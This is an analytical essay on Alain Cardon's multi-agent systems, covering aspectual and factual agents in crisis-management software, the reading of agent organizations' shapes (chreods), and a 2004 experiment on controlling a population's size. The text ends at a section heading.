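# Alain Cardon's multi-agent systems and the morphology of agent organizations

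## Why Cardon built systems from thousands of small agents

Alain Cardon is a French computer scientist who, from the mid-1990s, built software out of large numbers of small interacting programs called agents. He thought no designer could predict the behavior of such a system, so he proposed steering it while it ran by turning the states of its agents into geometric shapes, which he called the system's morphology. He first applied this to the communication systems that emergency services use in a crisis, and later to robots and a design for an artificial consciousness.

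In 1997 Cardon belonged to INSA Rouen, an engineering school in Normandy, and to LAFORIA, a laboratory of the University of Paris 6. By spring 1998 he was at LIP6, the same university's computer science laboratory, and he was still publishing from there in 2004. Several of his co-authors developed the approach in doctoral theses. Stéphane Durand (Le Havre, 1999) studied how to represent several points of view in one communication system, and Franck Lesage (Le Havre, 2000) studied how a program could interpret an exchange among many participants. Jean-Charles Campagne's 2005 thesis dealt with steering agent organizations by their shapes. Mickaël Camus, whose thesis followed in 2007, applied the method to robots. Camus and Cardon (2006) called it "morphology programming" in *Dynamic Programming for Robot Control in Real-time*.

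### Weak agents

For Cardon, an agent is a small program with its own state and rules that acts and exchanges messages with other agents. It has only a few states, unlike today's agents built on large language models. In a multi-agent system, the agents' interactions produce the behavior of the whole. Each agent has only part of the information, and there is no central controller.

Most authors call a system's behavior emergent if nobody could infer it from the behaviors of the parts. *Toward Adaptive Information Systems* (Cardon and Lesage, 1998) instead defines emergence as "the acknowledgement at a certain time, of a global stabilization aspect" in an organization that keeps modifying itself. That is, as the agents rearrange themselves, some feature of the arrangement settles, and something registers that it has settled. On the usual definition, a pattern such as a traffic jam can emerge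 without anything in the system registering it. Cardon's definition requires something to register the pattern, and if no human operator is there to do so, another part of the program must. Much of his architecture is an attempt to supply that part.

In the mid-1990s, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak and a strong notion of agent. A weak agent runs without intervention from a person or another program and regulates its own actions and state by predefined rules. It interacts with other agents when its task requires it, and it takes initiative instead of only waiting for input. A strong agent does all this and also has beliefs about its environment, desires that set its goals, and intentions that it carries out.

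Cardon builds his systems from weak agents, which individually have no beliefs, desires or intentions. He does this partly because these concepts come from human psychology, and the standard ways of representing knowledge in a computer capture them badly. A strong agent, which would have them, would also already be a complex autonomous system, so a designer who starts from strong agents has assumed much of what they set out to build. Cardon assumes instead that beliefs, desires and intentions exist only at the level of the whole organization, as patterns in the coordinated activity of many weak agents.

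Cardon and Lesage had made a similar argument in 1998, based on motivation. Motivated agents of the time usually had a finite list of motives, ranked by need, and a regulator that chose among them. The needs were numerical variables, and the agent was satisfied when they reached zero. Cardon and Lesage say that such an agent, given a single task, is just an automaton. An agent that had to set its own tasks would have to be concerned about something in its surroundings before it had any goal. They attributed this concern to the self-organization of a great many agents rather than to one well-structured agent.

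The last step is the weak one. A fixed list of motives cannot generate new ones, but the agents of Cardon and Lesage also come from a fixed list. Each stands for a category in an ontology, the designers' catalogue of concepts the system can handle. The organization adds a very large number of possible combinations, but the argument leaves open whether a combination of categories can amount to a motive. The early vocabulary is not quite settled either. Cardon and Lesage call these agents "cognitive", a term specialists usually reserve for agents that reason and plan, although each one is an automaton with four main states.

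### A system that nobody can specify in advance

The programs are small because they are weak agents, but there are thousands of them, in changing numbers, because of the problem Cardon was working on. In *A Model of Crisis Management System including Mental Representations*, Cardon and Durand (1997) looked at information systems for emergencies, in which police, firefighters, doctors and officials each see the situation differently and may contradict one another. A database can hold facts about vehicles, places and plans, but doubts about a colleague's report are harder to store in a fixed form, because which opinions matter, and how much, depends on the crisis as it unfolds.

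Cardon and Durand concluded that the structure of the software had to vary with the situation, so they represented judgments as agents that could copy themselves, merge, and take on one another's features. They called a multi-agent system the only model that allows such flexibility. They did not show this, though it was a reasonable assumption at the time. In *Modélisation des Systèmes Adaptatifs par Agents*, Cardon (1998) argued more generally that a mechanistic design does not fit software that simulates living organisms or societies, because such software behaves irregularly and develops on its own. He said the designer has to define an agent by its organization as well as its function.

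A cash machine is a good example of the conventional systems Cardon was moving away from. Its designers define every use in advance, including failures, then model and test each one. Even a very large cloud service can be conventional in this sense, as long as its functions follow from those of its subsystems.

Cardon brought the argument together in *Control and Behavior of a Massive Multi-agent System* (Cardon, 2002), presented at a workshop on "radical agent concepts" in McLean, Virginia, in January 2002, with proceedings published in 2003. The paper describes systems of several thousand agents, which he called massive multi-agent systems. The designer builds such a system step by step, turning more and more of the problem into agents. Each function is spread across the behavior of the organization rather than held by a single component. The number of agents, their internal structure,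 and their capacity to communicate all change while the system runs.

A complete specification would therefore have to describe parts that do not exist yet, and a detailed prediction would have to follow every such change through thousands of interactions. Cardon believed neither was possible and concluded that the system has to be controlled from within as it runs. A second organization of agents observes the first in real time, evaluates how its shape is changing, and uses the evaluation to modify it. The second organization then observes the result and repeats the process.

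A thermostat uses this kind of loop when it compares the measured temperature with the desired one and switches the heating on or off. Control engineers usually also have a model, typically a set of differential equations, from which they can calculate how a correction will change the output. Cardon has no such model, and nobody is likely to write down these equations, let alone solve them, for a population of programs that keeps changing its own membership. The second organization therefore has to learn from the running system which shapes go with good behavior.

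Cardon's premises are sounder than his conclusion. A system can be quite predictable as a whole even when its parts are not. Nobody can follow the molecules of a gas, for example, but its pressure is easy to predict. For Cardon's approach to work, something similar must be true of his agents, because reading their overall shape only helps if the shape is steadier than the agents that form it. That has to be tested, and it doesn't follow from the agents being unpredictable. It is also unclear what keeps the second organization in order, since it too consists of agents. In the 1998 design, the layer that analyzed the situation had far fewer agents than the lowest layer, which presumably helps. But Cardon and Lesage described the action of the topmost layer, which closed the loop, as "hard to stabilize".

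The loop also requires the designers to control the agents' code, since it works by changing how the agents behave. It suits systems built with it from the start and would be hard to add to a running system with many owners, such as the routers of the internet.

### The methods Cardon's group turned down

In *Massive multi-agent systems control*, written for a workshop at NASA's Goddard center in April 2004, Campagne, Cardon and colleagues briefly review other researchers' answers to the same difficulty. The simplest is manual tuning, in which the designer repeatedly adjusts the agents and runs the system. Campagne and colleagues dismiss it as feasible only for a couple of agents. The arithmetic supports them, because the number of pairs that might interact rises from one with two agents to about 12.5 million with five thousand.

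A more serious rival was the theory of adaptive multi-agent systems (AMAS), developed by the SMAC team at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse. According to the theory, if the agents cooperate to resolve the conflicts that arise locally, the system as a whole will behave properly, and the designer need not program its overall function.

In his Toulouse thesis, *Méthodologie de développement de systèmes multi-agents adaptatifs et conception de logiciels*, Picard (2004) starts from almost the same complaint as Cardon. The functions of a large application in a changing environment are hard to define, and specifications are often incomplete. But Picard adds that the components usually remain easy to identify and specify, so he advises specifying those and letting the function emerge from their cooperative interactions. In his method, ADELFE, the designer identifies the situations in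 which an agent would fail to cooperate and defines its cooperative attitude with those situations in mind. By 2004 the Toulouse school had built systems for online brokerage, flood forecasting, timetabling and a team of robots that transport resources. Picard acknowledged that only a small group around the theory's creators had built such systems, and he designed ADELFE to help others build them.

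Campagne and colleagues objected that the cooperative hypothesis is too restrictive, because not all self-adapting natural systems are locally cooperative. This does not refute the Toulouse claim that local cooperation is enough for good global behavior. Natural systems that adapt without local cooperation show only that it is not necessary.

The objection is more convincing as a point about scope. Cardon's agents compete by design. An agent that represents doubt tries to impose its view on the others, and in the 1998 version it could kill weaker agents. If such agents settled every conflict as soon as it arose, the system might hide the disagreements it was meant to display. The Toulouse school did not claim to cover every case, since Picard's method includes a step where the designer checks whether the problem suits cooperative agents.

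Genetic methods allow for uncooperative agents. The designer sets up a population, lets the more successful agents pass on their rules with variations, and repeats this over many generations. Cardon knew this kind of work. He had published on a genetic algorithm in a multi-agent system in 2000, and *Developping Agents Populations with Ethogenetics* (Landau and Picault, 2003) appeared directly after his own paper in the proceedings of the same 2002 workshop. Campagne and colleagues call the approach promising, but object that it leaves the designer with a system that is difficult to understand, whereas maintaining and controlling a system requires a deep understanding of how it works.

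That complaint partly applies to their own method, which supplies a correlation between certain shapes and certain behavior. They state this correlation as a hypothesis, and it may well be enough to steer the system. But it does not explain how the agents produce the behavior, and in that respect a designer with a good set of shapes may be little better off than one with a good set of evolved rules.

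### Shapes in place of roles

Campagne and colleagues proposed measuring each agent as it runs and treating the measurements as coordinates. Each agent becomes a point in an abstract space, and the organization becomes a cloud of points with some shape. They compare this to phase space in physics, whose axes are the quantities that fix a system's state, though there a single point usually represents the whole system. They hoped the method would be independent of the problem, because the description leaves out what the agents stand for, such as opinions about a fire.

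Most of the field described agent organizations differently. Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, define an organization as the roles, relationships and authority structures that govern a system's behavior. They sort organizations into hierarchies, coalitions, teams, markets and several other forms. In a hierarchy, for instance, data travels up and instructions travel down. Each agent deals with only a few others, which keeps its decisions manageable. But the system may lose cohesion if the top agent fails, and it slows down if too much raw data reaches that agent. Such a description lets a designer foresee a system's strengths and weaknesses before it runs. However, it requires roles that last long enough to name, and in a massive multi-agent system an agent may merge with another or change its structure at any moment.

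A cloud of points can still represent the organization despite that turnover, because the system can repeat the measurements. But it loses information about who may command whom. Two organizations with very different lines of authority could form the same shape unless the designer had built authority into the measurements.

Roles are also less rigid than this contrast suggests. Horling and Lesser report general agreement that no single form suits every situation, and they look forward to systems that select and adapt their own organization as they run. Cardon has a similar aim, but Horling and Lesser's approach requires researchers to map the possible forms first, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. Cardon's system has to discover good shapes as it runs, with no guarantee that it will find them.

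In Horling and Lesser's terms, Cardon's control scheme looks much like a hierarchy. Measurements go up from the first organization to the second, corrections come down, and the upper agents have the wider view. The agents that stand for doubt or urgency have no central controller among them, but the second organization is closer to being one. The fewer agents it has, the more vulnerable it is to the bottlenecks and single points of failure that Horling and Lesser list for hierarchies.

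## Aspectual agents and the crisis-management systems built with them

Cardon's first agents were meant to show the people managing an emergency where their views of it differed. An ordinary information system passes on a report, and perhaps what each emergency service has concluded from it, but not the reasoning behind those conclusions. Cardon and Durand thought this was dangerous because an unnoticed disagreement might surface only when one service disrupted another's plans, causing a second crisis.

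Cardon and Durand sorted what an emergency system has to handle into six levels. The lowest three cover physical objects, the space in which they develop, and planned movements. The fourth covers communication, the fifth covers people's values and intentions, and the sixth covers the power relations among them. Existing systems stopped at the fourth level, so Cardon and Durand built agents for the top two.

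### Parasitic agents

In the 1997 design, a "concrete agent" represents each participant, whether a person or a whole headquarters. When participants send or read a message, they can also give an opinion of the message or a colleague. The software turns the opinion into what Cardon and Durand call parasitic agents, each of which stands for a judgment such as doubt, distrust, incomprehension or trust. The parasitic agents attach themselves to the participant's concrete agent and try to alter its neighbors.

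A parasitic agent can grow in importance, which indicates, for example, that its participant doubts strongly. It can also multiply, which indicates that many participants doubt or that one participant doubts many things. It can clone itself exactly, make richer or simpler versions of itself, and merge with other parasites. Cardon and Durand expected the two kinds of growth to reinforce each other, since a widespread doubt tends to become important locally and a strong local doubt tends to spread.

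That feedback makes the system more than a tally of opinions, but it also creates a risk. Suppose five people each have a mild doubt about an evacuation plan. A tally would show five mild doubts, but if spreading makes a doubt stronger, the agents could end up representing a serious doubt that none of the five holds. This might be a useful early warning or a false alarm. Only the participants could settle which, and Cardon and Durand do not report asking them.

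Their prototype, written in Smalltalk, simulated communication between participants. Each participant had a message window, and a three-dimensional graphic showed which participants' judgments agreed or clashed. Cardon and Durand describe the simulator as a way to validate the categories of judgment, the display and the stability of the agents, but they give no results. They were already extending the prototype for use in the industrial area of Le Havre, a port in Normandy.

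### A message in the 1998 system

A year later the parasitic agents had become aspectual agents. An aspectual agent stands for one aspect of a situation, such as doubt or urgency, and competes with other agents to make that aspect count. Two texts from 1998 describe the system: a 69-page research report by Boukachour, Cardon and colleagues, *Conception d'un système multiagents adaptatif*, and the paper by Cardon and Lesage, which goes through the agents' behavior state by state.

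Suppose a fire officer tells the police that a road out of the plant is open, but has only heard this second-hand. In Cardon and Lesage's system the officer sends communicational data, which has three parts:

- the object of the message (the road is open)
- a qualification, chosen with the help of prompts on the screen (doubt)
- the intensity of the qualification (strong)

The system matches these parts to categories in its ontology, then creates or modifies aspectual agents in the officer's population of agents. Every participant has their own population. The effect of a message depends on which agents are already active. For example, if the officer has been doubting reports about roads all morning, the message strengthens agents that are already well established.

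Each agent that receives the message uses a table of proximities between terms to calculate how close the message is in meaning to its own category. This proximity and the intensity of the message determine whether the agent changes state. There are four states, and an agent for doubt would go through them as follows.

In the first, initialization, the agent checks whether the messages about doubt are numerous and strong enough for it to start. If they are, it moves to deliberation and queries the other aspectual agents about their states to determine whether the context favors it. If the context is unfavorable, the agent returns to initialization.

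A favorable answer moves the agent to the third state, decision, where the competition begins. The agent strengthens some agents and can kill weak ones. It also sends clones of itself into the populations of neighboring participants, which is how the officer's doubt reaches the police. If the agent succeeds, it enters the action state and starts to alter other agents' states. The system then treats doubt as a significant and lasting part of the officer's point of view.

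In the full design, each of the four states contains its own smaller automaton. The agent also records how quickly or with how much difficulty it reached its current state, and this record is called its velocity.

Cardon and Lesage give an example of how the system would help participants. A message asks its recipients to commit to an action under hierarchical control. From the state of the agents, the system can warn the sender that the recipients are unlikely to acknowledge the message correctly, so the sender knows to watch what comes in. The recipients see the demand for commitment as well as the text, and can reply that they doubt the predicted situation.

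The design depends on people labeling their messages honestly. Cardon and Lesage accept that a program cannot directly access a sender's intention and can use only what the sender declares. But a junior officer who would not tell a superior "I distrust your report" may not select "distrust" on a screen either, and in an emergency few people have time to label their messages.

Killing weak agents is a more serious problem. If one engineer doubts that a tank will hold and everyone else is confident, the agent for that doubt will probably be weak, and stronger rivals may remove it. The engineer's message would still reach its recipients as text. But a system for exposing disagreement should keep a lone, well-founded doubt, and nothing in the four states protects it.

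### The Le Havre test

Cardon and Lesage say that the Le Havre prototype "successfully passed a first test", in which participants went through the first stages of an emergency with the system's help. The test was a simulation based on the recorded events of an accident. They report no measure of performance and no comparison with a group that worked without the system, and they don't say how many people took part or what counted as success. They say the system should prevent misunderstandings and personal conflicts, but nearly the same sentence appears in the 1997 paper, so this was a hope that predated the test rather than a finding from it.

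The test also cannot have covered the whole design. Cardon and Lesage had worked most on the morphology agents, which detect shapes in the population of aspectual agents. They had only a limited number of analysis agents, which interpret those shapes, and were still implementing that layer. The decisional agents, which were to feed the interpretation back to the layers below, were also unfinished. The test showed at most that people could use the lower layers in a realistic exercise.

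### From opinions to facts

Hadhoum Boukachour, a co-author of the 1998 report, extended the work to preventive monitoring in a 2002 thesis at the University of Le Havre. Her system was meant to detect a crisis before it broke out, as well as to help manage one. In *Dynamic Representation of Information for a Decision Support System* (2006), Galinho, Coletta and colleagues traced their software through Boukachour's system to the work of Cardon, Durand and Lesage on interpreting what people say in a crisis. They had tested the architecture on a scenario from an emergency exercise at an oil plant in Le Havre, and had since redesigned it so that much of it would not depend on the subject area.

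The Le Havre group replaced aspectual agents with factual agents. A factual agent carries one reported fact, which the group calls a semantic feature. Kebair and Serin (2008), in *Multiagent Approach for the Representation of Information in a Decision Support System*, write a semantic feature as a key followed by one or more pairs of a qualification and a value:

(phenomenon#1, type, fire, location, #4510, time, 9:33)

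Semantic features are much easier to collect than opinions, because a sensor or a database can supply them and nobody has to admit to distrusting a colleague. But using them means returning to the kind of information that Cardon and Durand had found insufficient. Two features can contradict each other about a fire, but the format has no obvious place to record one officer's distrust of another. The closest it comes to recording doubt is an index of confidence, which Galinho and Serin attached to each observation in *Semantic Features and Factual Agents* (2004) but marked "not yet used".

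Factual agents compare their features on a scale from −1 to 1. A proximity of 1 means that two features are equal, 0.9 very close, 0.7 close and 0.4 quite close. At 0 they are neutral, and the negative values mirror the positive ones, with "different" in place of "close". The number is a product of three proximities, for time, space and meaning:

P = Pt × Pe × Ps

The proximity in meaning, Ps, comes from the ontology, where the designers fix it by hand. Galinho and Serin give "phenomenon" and "action" a proximity of 0.9, for example. The proximity in time depends on the difference Δt between two observations:

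Pt = 4e^(−Δt) / (1 + e^(−Δt))²

The proximity in space has the same form, with distance in place of time. Both equal 1 when there is no difference and fall toward 0 as the difference grows. Because the three are multiplied, contradictions also weaken as the time between reports grows. "The road is open" and "the road is blocked" are opposed if two people report them at the same moment, but close to neutral if the reports are far apart. This is sensible, since the road may have changed in between.

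A constant sets how quickly proximity falls as the time between two observations grows. With the formula above, two observations ten time units apart have a proximity in time of about 0.0002, so they are practically unrelated whatever their content. In a later version for a rescue simulator, described in *Information Modeling for a Dynamic Representation of an Emergency Situation*, Kebair and Serin (2009) multiply Δt by 0.2, which raises the proximity of the same two observations to about 0.42. The framework may be generic, but someone has to choose such constants for each application, and they determine which agents can affect each other at all.

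The factual agent has the same four states as in 1998, and Galinho and Serin describe a specific strategy for each. In initialization, it listens to other agents' features and waits for its internal variables to pass a threshold. In deliberation, it asks all the other agents for information and sorts them into close, neutral and opposed. In the decision state, it attacks one of its weakest enemies, and in the action state, it attacks some of its strongest. Once the agent reaches the action state, the layers above should treat its fact as relevant to the current situation. If support for the fact declines, the agent returns to the previous state.

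Kebair and Serin also give an agent the implicit goal of gathering as many allies (agents with positive proximity to it) as it can. When enough strong agents have gathered, the system is supposed to recognize the cluster as a scenario and compare it with past ones.

### Alaska in the game of Risk

The Le Havre group used Risk, a board game in which players move armies among 42 territories, because its simple data make it easier to see how an agent changes state. Galinho and colleagues also chose it because they could judge the results themselves, without emergency experts. Good advice from the system would help a player win, so they could easily tell whether the advice was good.

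Each agent has three main indicators, called pseudo-position (PP), pseudo-speed (PS) and pseudo-acceleration (PA). The designers define PP for each application. PS is the new PP minus the previous one, and PA is the change in PS over the same step.

For a territory in Risk, Kebair and Serin define PP as the current number of armies minus the previous number. In their example, Alaska falls from three armies to one, so its PP is 1 − 3 = −2. They don't calculate PS in this example, but if the previous PP was 0, PS would be −2 − 0 = −2. An agent needs a strictly positive PS to pass from deliberation to decision, so Alaska's agent would not make this transition or send the messages that go with it, one of support to a friend and one of aggression to an enemy.

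The rule stops looking reasonable when the next report comes in. The table shows the case where PP and PS were both 0 before the loss and the next report again gives one army.

| Report | Armies | PP | PS | PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 3 | 0 | 0 | |
| After the loss | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| No further change | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Alaska has gained nothing, but its PS is now 2 and the agent meets the condition. A territory that gains two armies in every report has a constant PP of 2 and a PS of 0, so its agent stays where it is. PP, despite its name, is already a rate of change, and PS measures how that rate changes. A territory that has just stopped losing armies therefore has a positive PS.

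Galinho and colleagues had used different rules in 2006. They calculated PP by multiplying a proximity by a coefficient, and a territory's agent passed from decision to action when PS and PA were both negative. An agent with Alaska's signs after the loss would have moved up to action, the strongest state, if it was already in the decision state. That could make sense if a player most needs to notice a territory under attack, but it means that "strong" has no fixed meaning across versions, even for the same game.

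Kebair and Serin concluded that the Risk test proved the model could represent a changing situation. They could follow each agent as the game went on, and they learned which of its parameters described the information best. This is a fair result for the lowest layer. Risk had been attractive because it offered a way to test whether the system's advice helps someone win, but that test had to wait because the layers that would produce advice were not yet connected. Working out the opponents' secret missions, one of the group's stated goals, also had to wait.

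### Fires in RoboCup Rescue

The group's next test bed was RoboCup Rescue, a simulator of a city after an earthquake, in which fire brigades, ambulance teams and police deal with fires, blocked roads and buried civilians. The brigades report what they see, and the Le Havre software turns the reports into factual agents. Kebair, Serin and Bertelle (2008), in *Agent-Based Perception of an Environment in an Emergency Situation*, describe a fire that had just started in the eighth cycle of a simulation. The agent representing the fire was already in the decision state, with PP = 207, PS = 3 and PA = 1. They took this as a sign that the fire was becoming more significant, but said the thresholds and proximity measures depended heavily on the application and still needed validation.

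Kebair and Serin's 2009 paper on information modeling replaces the three indicators with two. For a fire, the action indicator represents the damage and danger it could cause, and the plausibility indicator represents the chance of dealing with it. The agents' states also changed, so that the third is now the strongest and an agent in the fourth is dead. *Towards an Intelligent System for Risk Prevention and Emergency Management* (Kebair and Serin, 2009) names a fire agent's states after those of the fire: creation, burning, put out and off. The agents still help and attack one another, but their states now reflect what is happening to the fire more than whether an agent is winning an argument.

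The information-modeling paper follows one fire in detail. The fire's agent appears in cycle 30, reaches the third state in cycle 32, and stays there until the brigades put the fire out in cycle 48. The plausibility indicator has three peaks between cycles 38 and 46, which Kebair and Serin attribute to the presence of fire brigades. This shows little more than that the software works as designed, because the indicator's formula includes the number of nearby brigades. Each additional brigade raises the formula's main term by about 28%.

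A harder task is to recognize a situation that resembles an earlier one. Kebair and Serin first tried standard clustering algorithms, but could not immediately analyze the resulting clusters or reproduce them. *Agent-Oriented Approach for Detecting and Managing Risks in Emergency Situations* (Kebair and Serin, 2009) instead uses assessment agents, each of which looks for a group of factual agents that resembles one stored cluster. An assessment agent compares only the factual agents' numerical indicators and how many acquaintances each has, and ignores what the facts are about.

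They stored clusters from one simulated fire and looked for them in another where the brigades used a different strategy. Six seconds into the simulation, the two clusters expected at that stage had the highest relevance scores, 0.99 and 0.89 out of 1. The other two scored 0.80 and 0.67. Later in the simulation, the expected clusters again scored highest, at 0.83 and 0.80, but one of the others scored 0.78.

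These are the most encouraging numbers from the Le Havre systems, because the ranking could have come out wrong. But they come from two moments in variations of one scenario, and a lead of 0.02 could easily disappear in another run. The experiment also did not test the system's assumption that similar situations have similar consequences, so a high score does not establish that two situations call for the same response.

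Kebair and Serin limited the assessment to recognizing clusters, so it did not test decisions either. In *Agent-Based Decision Support System to Prevent and Manage Risk Situations* (Kebair and Serin, 2009), they were still designing and building the layer that would give decisions to the rescue teams. None of these papers reports that the simulated brigades saved more people or buildings with the software than without it.

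Five years later, *Towards a Multiagent Decision Support System for crisis Management* (Kebair, 2014) again showed factual agents responding to fires. When a fire flared up again in the 63rd second of a simulation, the agents immediately resumed their activity, then settled once it was out. Kebair was still working on how to form and store clusters, and wrote that the system needed a rigorous definition of a cluster and a way to measure the distance between two clusters.

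## How the shape of an agent organization is read and used to steer it

Cardon and Lesage had already worked on Kebair's cluster problem in 1998. They used a second population of agents to look for shapes among the aspectual agents.

### From agents to a landscape

Cardon and Lesage use the term "landscape" for the whole set of aspectual agents and the relations between them. The system describes each agent by a state vector, a list of n numbers, which makes the agent a point in the n-dimensional space Rⁿ. Various distance measures then determine which agents count as close.

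Participants could view parts of the landscape on their screens. They chose categories from the ontology, and the system plotted the number and strength of agents with opposite characteristics, from the first message to the latest. A commander could see, for instance, whether the agents for "getting worse" or those for "being solved" were growing in number or strength.

Which agents count as close depends heavily on how the designer picks and scales the numbers. Suppose there are only two, an agent's strength and its velocity. An agent for doubt at (8, 2) is then closer to one for urgency at (7, 2) than to one for trust at (8, 5). If the designer measures velocity in units ten times as large, the three agents move to (8, 0.2), (7, 0.2) and (8, 0.5), and trust becomes the nearest neighbor of doubt. A program that looks for clusters may then find different ones, even though the emergency has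 not changed.

### From points to chreods

A network of small processing cells sits between the aspectual agents and the agents that look for shapes. It receives the state vectors and passes on only what has changed, so the agents that look for shapes don't have to search the whole landscape each time.

That layer starts with pre-morphology agents, each with a position, a weight and a range of action. When a new one appears, the existing agents may attract it. Agents that come together form larger and larger "morphology wells", which become morphology agents, each representing a shape in the landscape.

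The result can depend on the order of events. Suppose three pre-morphology agents of equal weight appear at positions 0, 2 and 4 on a line. Each can attract another from up to 2.5 away, and two that merge settle at their midpoint. If they appear in that order, the first two merge at 1, and the third is too far away to join. In the reverse order, the agents at 4 and 2 merge at 3, and the one at 0 stays alone. Some dependence on history may be intended, since Cardon and Lesage describe the landscape as a memory of everything the participants have expressed. But a system that compares today's shapes with earlier ones would have to distinguish differences caused by the situation from those caused by the order of events.

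The morphology agents then exchange messages, strengthening some of the links between them and destroying others. This produces star-shaped clusters, each with one morphology agent at the center and others linked to it more or less strongly. Cardon and Lesage call such a cluster a chreod, and it marks a general feature of the landscape. The biologist Conrad Waddington coined the word for the path that a developing organism tends to return to after a disturbance.

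The four types of chreod are singularity, contradiction, concordance and non-situability. In the example of the fire officer's report about the road, a contradiction would presumably form if the officer's agents for doubt faced strong agents for trust among the police. A concordance would form if several services doubted the report. A singularity would be a feature that stands apart from the rest, and non-situability would apply to a feature that the system cannot place in relation to the others.

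The singularity type lets the design represent the lone engineer's doubt, provided the agent for that doubt survives long enough to form a shape. The morphology agents also reinforce themselves as they group. Cardon and Lesage wanted this effect, which they compared to human concern, because concern makes an observer concentrate on one point of view instead of reading everything neutrally. The system's picture of a crisis is therefore selective before any reasoning starts.

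### Interpreting the shapes

The analysis agents interpret the chreods to work out what is happening in the emergency, for example where the facts do not fit the plans or where the participants see things differently. Constructing agents, each a small expert system, supply them with information from stored plans and past events. In Cardon and Lesage's example, the analysis agents relate a proposed action to holiday traffic and to weather unprecedented for the time of year. They then summarize the risks and suggest how the situation could develop.

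A conventional expert system applies rules to facts, and often has meta-rules that select which rules to apply. In the 1998 design, the chreods do part of this selection. A contradiction in the landscape can direct the system to the knowledge needed to investigate it, even if no one wrote a rule for that particular disagreement. This is probably the best argument for reading shapes in a crisis system, and it would have been worth testing shape reading against a simple list of who disagrees with whom.

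Up to this point, information flows in one direction, from messages to aspectual agents, then to chreods and analysis. The decisional agents were meant to send feedback to the earlier stages. A decisional agent could create, strengthen or suppress chreods, and so choose which analysis agents became active. It could also change the states of the aspectual agents directly.

Cardon and Lesage's example shows how much power a decisional agent would have over the system's interpretation of a situation. One such agent might lead the system to treat the situation as under control because the prefect, the state's local representative, is issuing orders. If things then got worse, the system would blame the other participants. A different decisional agent might look for contradictions between the orders and their execution, and neglect the chain of command. Cardon and Lesage accept that the resulting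 analysis is "not strictly rational" and expect the agents' behavior to depend heavily on the decision makers' wishes.

This is a serious drawback for emergency software, because the same messages could produce a reassuring or an alarming picture depending on which decisional agent prevailed. And because decisional agents can alter aspectual agents, the system could change the opinions it was built to display.

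### The control loop of 2004

Cambier, Piron and Cardon (2002), in *Self-adaptive systems using a massive multi-agent system*, extended the geometric idea beyond crisis communication. They proposed representing an agent organization in a "morphologic agent space", and managing a robot's behavior was one of the problems they had in mind. Campagne and colleagues then presented a simpler and more general control model at the 2004 NASA workshop.

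The model has three organizations. In the aspectual organization, each agent has an aspectual vector, a set of measurements that describe its activity and its place in the organization. The morphological organization turns the whole set of vectors into shapes. The analysis organization learns which shapes accompany good or bad behavior and steers the aspectual agents according to a guideline from the designer, such as keeping some global variable near a given value.

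The analysis organization now does the steering, so there are no separate decisional agents. In 1998 the distances between agents partly reflected how close their categories were in meaning, whereas Campagne and colleagues use only activity and organizational state. This makes the method more general, but a shape can no longer be interpreted directly.

To steer the system, the analysis organization can give orders directly to the aspectual agents, or it can choose a shape that worked well in the past and tell the morphological agents that it would be more appropriate than the current one. The second method needs a way to turn a desired shape back into a change in behavior, which Campagne and colleagues call the "reciprocal" of the measurement.

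If s is an agent's state and m is the measurement, the agent's vector is v = m(s). The reciprocal starts from a target vector v* and changes the agent's behavior so that its future measurements move toward v*. This is weaker than a mathematical inverse, which would give a state whose vector is exactly v*. The agent may never reach the target if its measurements also depend on what other agents do.

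### Keeping a population near fifty

Campagne and colleagues tried the model on a population of agents that need energy to survive. The agents can extract energy from a shared environment or ask one another for it. An agent that receives a request cooperates or refuses. If it refuses, the asker fights it, and both lose energy, though the asker loses less. An agent whose energy drops below zero dies, and one that collects enough can clone itself.

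The control system adjusts each agent's eagerness, a variable that influences whether the agent attacks others. The aspectual vector contains a single number, supremacy, which is meant to express how comfortable an agent's position is. Campagne and colleagues set it equal to the agent's energy. The shape is a histogram of supremacy across the population, centered on the mean and normalized.

One analysis agent handles the control. It collects the histograms and uses the number of agents to sort them into good and bad. It intervenes only when the population goes out of bounds, by having the morphological agent compute feedback from the difference between the good and bad histograms. The aspectual agents receive this feedback as a recommendation to change their supremacy, and try to follow it by changing their eagerness.

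The target was 50 agents, with anything from 40 to 60 allowed. In each run of 1,000 cycles, Campagne and colleagues measured how far the population was outside this range at each cycle and added up these errors. They averaged the result for each analysis agent over ten runs. They ran 500 tests without control and only 200 with it, because controlled tests took longer to compute.

Control improved the system's behavior in 85% of cases and made it worse in 15%. Campagne and colleagues take these figures from cumulative curves and do not explain what they compared each controlled test with. The 500 uncontrolled tests and 200 controlled tests cannot be matched one to one. If the comparison was with the median uncontrolled test, about 100 of the 200 controlled tests would have done better even if control had no effect. About 170 did better, which would still be a clear effect, but the percentages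 do not show how large the improvements were.

Campagne and colleagues suggest that some initial populations may have caused the failures. The analysis agent has learned nothing when a test begins, and these populations may not let it discover suitable shapes, so it learns the wrong ones and steers badly. This is plausible, since an agent that has rarely seen the population within bounds has few good histograms to aim for. They could have checked it by giving an analysis agent trained in a successful test one of the populations on which control had failed.

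They also noticed that in some cases fewer than half of the aspectual agents needed to comply for the population to stay at an appropriate level. This could mean that the method works even when many agents don't comply, or that those populations needed little control.

### What the histogram leaves out

Suppose five agents have energies of 2, 4, 4, 6 and 9. Their mean is 5, so their deviations from it are −3, −1, −1, 1 and 4. If "normalized" means that the bars show shares of the population, the histogram that the analysis agent works with shows 40% of the agents at −1 and 20% at each of −3, 1 and 4.

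If every agent gains three units of energy, the energies become 5, 7, 7, 9 and 12 and the mean becomes 8, but the deviations and the histogram stay the same. Doubling the original population in proportion, to two agents at 2, four at 4, two at 6 and two at 9, does not change the histogram either. A population of 45 agents in these proportions, which is within bounds, has the same shape as one of 90, which is far outside them.

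So the shape does not contain the population size, and the analysis agent must learn any connection between the two. There may well be one; for instance, crowded agents might fight more, and the fights might leave a typical spread of energies. But a connection is not guaranteed, and when a good and a bad population have the same histogram, the difference between their shapes is zero and gives no basis for a correction. This could explain some of the failures just as well as a bad start could.

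Another drawback of centering on the mean is that it hides agents' absolute energy levels, which determine when they die or clone. If each of the original five agents loses three units, the weakest falls to −1 and dies. If the five higher-energy agents lose the same amount, they all survive, even though the two populations had identical shapes before the loss.

Campagne and colleagues chose histograms because they are easy to compare, and normalizing them lets the system compare populations of different sizes. But a second number, such as the mean energy, would have restored some of the lost information with almost no extra computation. They propose adding more aspects of the agents' behavior to the vector and following how shapes change over time.

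### How much the shape contributed

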